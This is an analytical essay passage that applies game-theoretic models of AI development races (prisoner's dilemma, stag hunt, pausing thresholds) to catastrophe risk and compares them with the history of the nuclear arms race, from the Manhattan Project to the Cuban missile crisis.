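The following numbers are an illustration, chosen for easy arithmetic, and not estimates. Suppose that a single developer can race for powerful AI or abstain, which yields 0. Racing is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, where *p* is again the probability of catastrophe, *B* the benefit and *L* the loss. The developer does better by racing if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 0, no risk is worth taking. If *L* is 4, a benefit of 1 justifies any risk below 0.2, and a benefit of 2 justifies any risk below one third. As in Amodei's account, this developer perceives the risk accurately and accepts more of it because the benefit is larger. In Harris's account of attention, the developer underestimates the risk. A developer with a benefit of 1 who perceives only half the true risk will race until the true risk reaches 0.4. In this example, halving the perceived risk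 raises the true risk a developer will accept by more than doubling the benefit does.

Now add a rival who will race whatever happens and whose victory would cost the first developer *D*. Assume that a second racer leaves *p* unchanged and that each wins half the time. The first developer's expected payoffs are

- from holding back: −(1 − *p*)*D* − *pL*
- from racing: (1 − *p*)(*B* − *D*)/2 − *pL*

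Racing is better by (1 − *p*)(*B* + *D*)/2, which is positive whenever *B* + *D* is above 0 and catastrophe is not certain. The harm from a catastrophe doesn't appear in the formula because the developer faces the same risk either way. Even if *B* is 0, fear of the rival is enough to make racing the better choice.

Benefits matter more before either side has decided. The next table gives one player's payoffs at three levels of risk, with *B* = 1, *D* = 1 and *L* = 4.

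| Outcome for one player | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.3 | Risk 0.1 with one racer, 0.4 with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| It holds back alone | −1.3 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Both race | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

One set of payoffs can produce all three games, so the dispute over which game AI resembles is largely about the risk. At a risk of 0.3, the players are in a stag hunt, and each needs only to be sure that the other will hold back. If the benefit rises from 1 to 2, racing alone is worth 0.2 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. It also becomes one if the benefit stays at 1 but both players perceive only half the risk. In these terms, the bright-side argument is that AI's benefits turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to race even if the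 other holds back, so an agreement works only if it punishes cheats.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the harm from losing, *D*, never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, since it doesn't affect what a player gains by racing alone. But players need to trust each other more to hold back when *D* is larger. At a risk of 0.3 and a *D* of 1, a player should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to do the same. If *D* rises to 3, that threshold becomes 74%.

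### How much safety racers give up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that everybody races and ask how careful each team will be. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

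A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

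*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues work out similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
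| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. The exception is a race in which skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In such a race only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

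In this model, enmity is the difference in value to a team between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. If AI brings benefits that everyone enjoys whoever builds it, such as a cure for cancer, even a losing team has more to lose from a disaster, so enmity falls and the teams take more care. Only benefits that the winner keeps, such as profits, raise enmity and lead teams to take less care. The bright-side argument usually groups cures and profits together, even though they have opposite effects in the model.

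*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by developers to share extreme profits. Its formula for expected payoffs shows that racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. When *μ* is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 who know each other's capabilities would each expect a payoff of about 0.17, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution.

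### Leaders, laggards and safety research

Competitors in a real race can wait before deploying a technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this with two states that gain knowledge of a dangerous technology over many rounds. Knowledge has three levels, and in each round each state has a fixed chance of moving up one. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to make, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe. Each state gets −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* measures enmity and is always below 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

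One result is that safety research can raise the total risk of disaster. In an example with fairly low enmity, one state starts ahead of the other. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and the states deploy only the weaker version if the trailing state catches up. If researchers cut the risk from 21% to 16%, each deployment becomes safer, but both states now deploy the most powerful version, so a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further safety progress reduces the total risk, because states that already deploy the most powerful version can't become more reckless. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk when the states are bitter enemies.

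Hatz credits the paper with showing that races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, but this holds only under some conditions. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too crude to win with, the laggard waits until it has caught up to gamble, so close races are more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with the technology it has, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is just far enough behind that he can win only by cutting a corner. The pattern also holds in their versions of the model with three states and with disasters that harm only the state that caused them.

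People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain their decisions. Because a laboratory game involves no real catastrophe, these results support the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size.

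A leader could also offer the laggard a deal to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides.

### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

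Mutual assured destruction assumes that people will avoid a disaster if it is bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails for AGI. In standard investment theory, a player who might lose heavily from an irreversible step does better to wait. But if one state's AGI goes wrong, a state that waited suffers as much as the one that deployed. The loss from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether a state deploys or waits, so it cancels out of the decision, as *pL* does in the illustration above.

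This produces what Tan calls a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger because it lowers the value of deploying without changing anyone's choice. He expects that smaller disasters won't deter anyone either, as long as the winner still takes everything. He proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or making the winner share the prize.

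In January 2026, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an essay that applies the idea to Washington and Beijing. According to the essay, both governments know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first, and states regard certain defeat as worse than probable catastrophe. Tan's cancellation requires only that holding back would not make the catastrophe less likely, so it applies even if no government ranks the outcomes that way.

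Katzke and Futerman disagree, arguing that racing adds to the danger. They start from the racers' own premises, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. A state about to lose such a race would have reason to attack before its rival won, so racing makes war more likely. It also makes loss of control more likely, and victory would concentrate enough power to endanger democracy at home. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when a state compares racing with holding back, and each state has a reason to hold back if it can trust the other to do the same.

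Two studies from the research organization RAND also leave room for cooperation. According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reports that dangers that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. Tan replies that the first study describes states deciding whether to start a race, whereas he describes a race in which the rival is already accelerating.

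*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before a pause serves a state's own interests. In its model, one state is ahead of the other, and each either pauses or races. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The catastrophe doesn't cancel out here because a state that pauses may still win later, and would win safely.

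They measure the cost of catastrophe in units of a safe victory, so a cost of 3 is three times as bad as winning is good. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these minimum costs:

| Conditions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
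| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the first number and pause above the second. Between the two, they face a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. Greater uncertainty about the technology encourages restraint because cutting corners is then less likely to secure a lead.

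Larger benefits discourage restraint in this model. If victory becomes twice as valuable, the harm from a catastrophe falls from 3 units to 1.5 relative to the value of victory, and the states in the first row of the table move from a stag hunt to a race. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their formulas are easy to check, but the conclusion that a pause may be closer than people assume also depends on how leaders weigh the catastrophe, which can't be derived from the formulas.

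### Racing or pacing over time

In the newest of these models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, choosing anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge supports. Once it goes above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's rises, with *α* larger than *β*.

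In the simplest version, the danger per unit of time is a constant *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two thresholds:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the racing strategy is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the safety limit cannot keep pacing forever.
- If *λ* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing remains an equilibrium and constant racing does not.

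The term 1 − *g* is the extra speed that a firm gains by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. The product (*α* − *β*)(1 − *g*) is the extra growth in profits when both firms race. If the danger is smaller than this, racing is worthwhile even for the two firms jointly. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the higher rate *α*, so the danger must be greater to make constant racing irrational.

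In this model, more profitable AI (a higher *α*) raises both thresholds, so firms tolerate more danger before they will pace. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and pacing is possible at a danger of 0.9. If *α* rises to 3, the thresholds become 1 and 1.5, and the same danger is too low to sustain pacing. Stronger rivalry (a higher *β*) lowers only the first threshold. This widens the middle region, in which pacing depends on what each firm expects of the other.

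In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from that middle region, a firm with a small lead slows down to the pace of safety. If its rival catches up and then does the same, both are safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing from the start is worth 0.3448, a small difference but enough to make a rational firm race.

Restraint can therefore survive in a race that has already begun, contrary to what Tan's model suggests, as long as each firm can see the other's progress and respond to a betrayal by racing. When firms can hide a new model for some time before releasing it, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds, and in the middle region pacing fails if the delay is too long. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous because it tempts teams to gamble, but the teams in their model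 choose once and can't react to each other. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use information to keep a bargain.

### What survives when the assumptions change

The suicide region depends heavily on the assumption that a race has a single winner. Tan sets the loser's payoff near zero. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that AI could soon give the United States the power to impose its will on China. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed there. Without a decisive advantage, a race might end in a standoff like that of the Cold War, with both sides better armed but no safer. States would still feel pressure to race, because coming second would still be worse than winning, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model players race when the risk is low even without a finish line. But a less severe catastrophe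 would be enough to support restraint, as the last row of Roussel and colleagues' thresholds shows. They also note that if losing does not end a state's program, the loser may go on to build its own superintelligence, which creates another chance for something to go wrong.

The models also assume that players know what the prize is worth. If superintelligence might be impossible, or less useful than its makers hope, a lone developer has less reason to take a risk. A developer who faces a committed rival still races, because the rival might get the prize even if it is unlikely to exist. The assumption that the rival is committed is often the weakest part of this reasoning. Mateusz found that the Chinese government seemed, as of early 2025, to be more interested in particular applications of AI than in a bid for world domination. He warns that an American crash program could provoke the race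 it was meant to win. In a stag hunt, a mistaken belief that the other player will race is enough to start one.

The claim that fear of a rival is enough to cause a race assumes a fixed *p*. In the illustration, where one racer creates a risk of 0.1, a second racer does better to stay out if its entry would push the risk above about 0.33, so the claim holds for small increases in danger but not large ones. The risk might also fall as the technology improves, as Amodei hopes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favors pacing, but if the danger rises steadily as capability gets further ahead of safety, racing remains possible however fast that progress is. Stafford and colleagues' result about safety research is a reason not to count on partial progress. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers move faster, but only they bear the risk. Tan's cancellation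 then disappears, because a developer can avoid the harm by being careful.

Finally, neither the United States nor China is a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president is also trying to win the next election, which can reward moves that harm the country later. Companies also compete within each country, which makes Armstrong and colleagues' result about the number of teams relevant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone, and that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if they could not bear to lag behind a rival.

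The leaders who make the decisions may also have different payoffs from their citizens. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* objected that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. In the illustration, a citizen who stands to gain 1 and lose 4 would accept a risk of up to 20%. A leader who stood to gain 4 and lose 4 would accept up to 50%, even if both had the same information about the danger.

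## What the history of the nuclear arms race shows about racing

The American atomic bomb project began with the belief that a rival was racing to build a bomb. That belief was reasonable in 1939 but wrong by mid-1942.

### The race against a German bomb

The German war office had a secret nuclear project within five months of the chemist Otto Hahn's discovery of fission. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, warned the British government that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb. They wrote that the best reply was a counter-threat with a similar bomb, and that Britain should therefore start production even if it never meant to attack with one.

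Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the Second World War "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers tried to develop the weapon. All five knew about fission and were at war, but only the United States made an all-out effort, and it nearly didn't. A badly run committee spent $15 million over three years, and its head filed away a British report that a bomb was feasible. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered it. The Americans then spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years.

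American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), which draws on the Manhattan Project's archives. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence to support this and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. They did, but at about the same time they decided that a bomb would take too much effort to matter in the war.

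The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence thought the German program was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final, given continuing reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told congressmen that they were probably in a race, but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense.

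The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 they found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later pointed out that the discovery came eight months before the first American test. Groves wanted more proof and did not get it until the spring of 1945.

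Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos because the race was over. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral scruples about the work and left it to others to decide how it would be used. The money already spent was another reason to continue. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Leó Szilárd that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

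The German threat got the Manhattan Project started, but by the time that threat disappeared, the project had other reasons to continue. This is the clearest historical warning for anyone who justifies an AI program by pointing to a rival. One of those other reasons was curiosity, which is also a benefit of a sort to the people doing the work, so in that limited sense the bomb had a bright side. That benefit did not make Rotblat's colleagues overlook the danger, but many of them put off thinking about the danger until after the test.

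The essay *Are you really in a race?*, written for people who worry about AI risk, goes further, arguing that the scientists who pressed for the bomb may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade to deter a weapon that did not exist. Nobody can verify the estimate of a decade. But Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew, since Germany had started early and could have afforded the attempt. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb.

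The Germans also kept their work secret, whereas Chinese companies release capable models for anyone to download. American officials today can therefore be sure that competitors exist, but they may be wrong about those competitors' goals. In 1942 racing seemed the cautious choice, because an unnecessary race seemed far less terrible than letting Hitler be the only one with the bomb. Racing is no longer the cautious choice if an AI race can itself cause a catastrophe.

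### Whether a test would ignite the atmosphere

The bomb's designers once feared that it might destroy the world. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Edward Teller first raised the fear at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. An atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the energy released heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction would spread around the earth. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, who recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk.

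Hans Bethe studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he says in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Edward Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, check more carefully, and the two of them wrote up the argument with Cloyd Marvin in 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. The reaction can sustain itself only if it releases more energy than the gas loses. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value, and the loss was still larger at every temperature.

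The margin was fairly thin. The ratio of energy loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 as the air got hotter, according to the summary quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a far larger bomb than anyone was planning, and they found another way the gas would lose energy. Even so, they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

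Accounts conflict on when physicists did the calculations. One on the website of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says they did them only after the first test. Bethe and Ord both date them to 1942, and the later date may come from the 1946 paper. Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* raises the question of whether people today would accept such a limit. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. The source of Compton's figure is also unclear, since the 1946 paper gives an energy ratio and no probability.

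Ord admires the scientists for checking but not the way they did it. Secrecy ruled out independent reviewers, and everyone involved wanted his country to have the bomb. The later Castle Bravo test, in 1954, shows how much this could matter. Los Alamos expected 5 megatons, but the yield was three times that. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the form they were relying on. They made this mistake even though they had spent longer on the calculation than on the one about the atmosphere and knew more about fusion by then. Ord recommends giving one team the job of arguing against a test and having another repeat the analysis independently.

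Encouragingly, scientists who believed they were racing Hitler still stopped to check the risk, and one of their leaders said he would rather lose the race than take the chance. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do the same. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that in May 2025 he called on them to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. His own estimate of the danger from highly advanced AI is 90%.

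Bethe, however, could rely on well-tested laws about how nuclei repel each other and how hot gas radiates. No comparable laws describe how a superintelligence would behave, which is partly why Tegmark's figure can be so much higher than Hinton's. The wartime check also took little effort and produced the answer everyone wanted. Nobody knows what Compton would have done if the probability had been one in a thousand and Germany still seemed to be ahead.

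### Spies and the length of the American lead

John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had given Soviet intelligence a summary of the British feasibility report by September 1941, around the time American scientists saw the report. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. By one Soviet estimate, the stolen material came to 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord reports that historians often estimate the espionage saved the Soviet program one to two years.

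Efforts to keep secrets sometimes revealed them. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading physicists had vanished from the journals and concluded that the Americans must be building a bomb. After Hiroshima the United States published an official account of the project, then cut a sentence about a problem that can shut down reactors. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and found the missing sentence. The most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built at all, which no government could hide after using one.

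The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, almost four years earlier than American intelligence had expected. Later leads were shorter, as Ord's dates show:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 | 1 to 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1 year |

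The Soviet hydrogen bomb has two dates because the 1953 device got most of its power from fission. The missile dates are open to argument too. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, fifteen months before the United States did, so by that measure the Americans were behind.

Ord calculates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite the isolation and security of Los Alamos. He bases his advice that AI developers should not put off safety work on these leaks.

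His figures are about ideas, though, and building a bomb takes more than ideas. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description for nearly four years before its first test, because it was short of uranium and had to build reactors. Using a stolen AI model requires no such industry, and a lead in AI may be short even without theft. The historian Ferguson (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Anthropic expected others to match Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, within 6 to 18 months. He thinks OpenAI may have matched it already.

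Soviet spies may have achieved more than spies usually can. Many of these agents were convinced communists who spied without pay for a country that was then an ally. Britain and the United States, by contrast, did surprisingly little spying on the German nuclear program until late in the war, although they had started their own programs because they feared it. Ord accepts the objection but guesses that espionage will remain effective.

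### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 led to an argument in Washington about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. That October a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised against a crash program. They thought the weapon too destructive to have any use but killing civilians on a vast scale, and they argued that existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They expected the United States to be able to detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

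President Truman decided on January 31, 1950, to go ahead with developing the hydrogen bomb. Participants recalled that he asked whether the Russians could build it, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. By their account, the Russians' ability to build the bomb was reason enough, whatever they intended. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

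The hydrogen bomb fits the bright-side argument poorly. It had no medical or commercial benefits, and the advisers who opposed it saw its danger clearly. Truman chose to develop it anyway because he feared that a rival would have it alone. In the previous section's illustration, *B* was close to zero for ordinary citizens and *D* was large. Benefits may make an AI race harder to stop, but the hydrogen bomb shows that a race can be hard to stop without them.

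In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stock, so *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* goes too far in concluding from the bomb's history that people will build any weapon they can. But one country's restraint did not stop its rival. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, assumed that the Americans were cheating, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history, racing against an American program that no longer existed.

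Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint on the weapon as either a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to develop one. But Fermi and Rabi's proposal depended only on detecting a test, not on Stalin's goodwill, and the American stockpile of atomic bombs would have limited the damage from a betrayal. A government that made the same offer about superintelligence could not count on detecting a breach. And if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage, that government's older models would be of little use for retaliation.

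### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s, American intelligence twice credited the Soviet Union with a large force it did not have. *Are you really in a race?* describes both cases, relying heavily on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war at the research organization RAND and later leaked the Pentagon Papers.

| | What American intelligence expected | What the Soviet Union had | What the United States had |
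|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers | Hundreds (estimates of 1954–57) | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 | More than 2,500 by 1957 |
| Intercontinental missiles | Several hundred by 1960 or 1961 | Four in 1961 | About 40 in 1961 |

The bomber figures overstate the contrast a little, because they leave out a second Soviet long-range bomber, the Tu-95, and count American planes of more than one type. The missile figures come from Ellsberg's account of a secret 1961 estimate. By then, American satellites had photographed many of the places where missiles might be.

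The missile gap frightened people because a few hundred Soviet missiles might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks at RAND in the summer of 1958 and did not join its generous pension plan, because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. When he saw the figure of four Soviet missiles, he concluded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given up his only chance of a disarming first strike. Khrushchev was bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but the United States built missiles in response.

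Khrushchev's bluff should make people wary of what AI companies claim. A company also has reasons to sound further ahead than it is, such as attracting investors and staff, and a rival who believes it may cut corners to catch up. Governments can test a released model for themselves, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile, but they can't test what a rival has not released. They can count data centers in satellite images, as they once counted launch pads, but this tells them less than a count of missiles did, because it doesn't show whether the work inside has led to a breakthrough or a failure.

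Better information would not necessarily have ended the race either. After 1961 American leaders knew they were far ahead, yet they still deployed about a thousand intercontinental missiles. Intelligence sometimes underestimated the threat too, as the surprise Soviet atomic test of 1949 shows. An essay about mistaken races will naturally include more overestimates than underestimates.

The missile gap also counts against the first claim in the bright-side argument, that nobody wanted nuclear war and everybody knew it. In 1958 some of the best-informed people in America thought the Soviet Union might start one, or use the threat to blackmail the West. A year earlier Henry Kissinger had argued in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* that the threat of all-out war was too dangerous to be credible. Ferguson notes that limited nuclear war then became part of NATO's plans for defending Europe.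 The shared dread that Tristan Harris describes was missing for at least the first dozen years of the race.

### Cuba, and the warheads that followed

On October 21, 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, gave a speech that showed Moscow the United States no longer believed in the missile gap. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, who had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and that he responded by exploding the largest bomb ever tested, on October 30. The test was probably not a response to the speech, because Khrushchev had announced it before Gilpatric spoke. But Khrushchev did learn from the speech that the United States knew how weak his long-range forces were, and within a year he was secretly putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, from where they could reach American cities.

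President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962. He demanded their removal and had the navy stop ships carrying weapons to the island. On October 27 American ships dropped signaling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, in secret, to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later put the odds of war at "between one in three and even".

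In 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing bombs above ground. Some of the ideas behind later agreements were older than the crisis. Scholars at a joint Harvard–MIT seminar had worked on them in 1960 and 1961, at the height of the fear about missiles, and several later joined the government. If AI causes a similar fright, officials may have little time to invent a plan and will probably use one that already exists.

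The crisis led the two governments to talk and to agree on one rule about testing, but the race to build more warheads continued for another quarter of a century. The American stockpile grew until 1967, when it reached about 31,000 warheads, and the world total peaked in 1986 at about 70,000, more than twice what it had been during the crisis. Ferguson puts today's world total at about 12,300, and it is rising again as China adds to its arsenal. The Berlin crisis of 1961, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a checkpoint, produced no treaty.

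The peaceful outcome of the nuclear arms race doesn't show that rivals can safely race for decades, because a world that avoided war by luck would have the same record as one that was never in much danger. Nobody can rerun the one case without the Cuban crisis, or with a different president, to see how often it ends in war. If Kennedy's lower figure of one in three was right and there had been three such crises, the chance of getting through all of them without war would have been (2/3)³, or about 30%.

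If a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it, so our survival is only weak evidence about how likely extinction was. This survivorship bias is weaker for wars that would have left historians alive, as most plausible nuclear wars would have before the arsenals grew so large. It could apply fully to loss of control over a superintelligence. Ord's wartime comparison of five programs avoids this problem, but it concerns how governments start building a weapon and is not evidence of how a race between two armed rivals ends.

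### Ferguson's parallel with 1957 to 1962

Ferguson argues that the world is back in the late 1950s and early 1960s. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of American AI companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the companies to the New York mafia families whose war over a new market in narcotics inspired *The Godfather*. He compares the superpowers' race to the nuclear race that led up to the Cuban missile crisis, and he expects the next such crisis to be over Taiwan, the home of TSMC. China might, for instance, claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and dare the United States to resist.

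He also draws a parallel with the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In his view, Mythos gave the Americans a similar though shorter monopoly, so China may decide to act before they can use it in a crippling cyberattack. This is hard to reconcile with his Cuba parallel, because before Cuba both superpowers had nuclear weapons and could do each other terrible harm, while in the late 1940s only the United States could. What the weaker side should do depends partly on which period applies.

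The years of American monopoly offer little support for Ferguson's fear of a preemptive move. Stalin had four years to seize something vital before the Americans built up their arsenal. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but he avoided war and put his effort into spies and reactors. Ferguson answers that Truman's government was strikingly restrained and that today's is not. But Stalin could not have counted on that restraint, and he had just watched the United States destroy two cities. The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence for Ferguson, because the Soviet Union, which was behind, took an enormous gamble, much like the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

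The mafia comparison has a different weakness. In Ferguson's account, the wars among the families lasted until federal trials broke up their ruling commission in the mid-1980s. A government could take similar action against companies, but no court has that power over the United States and China.

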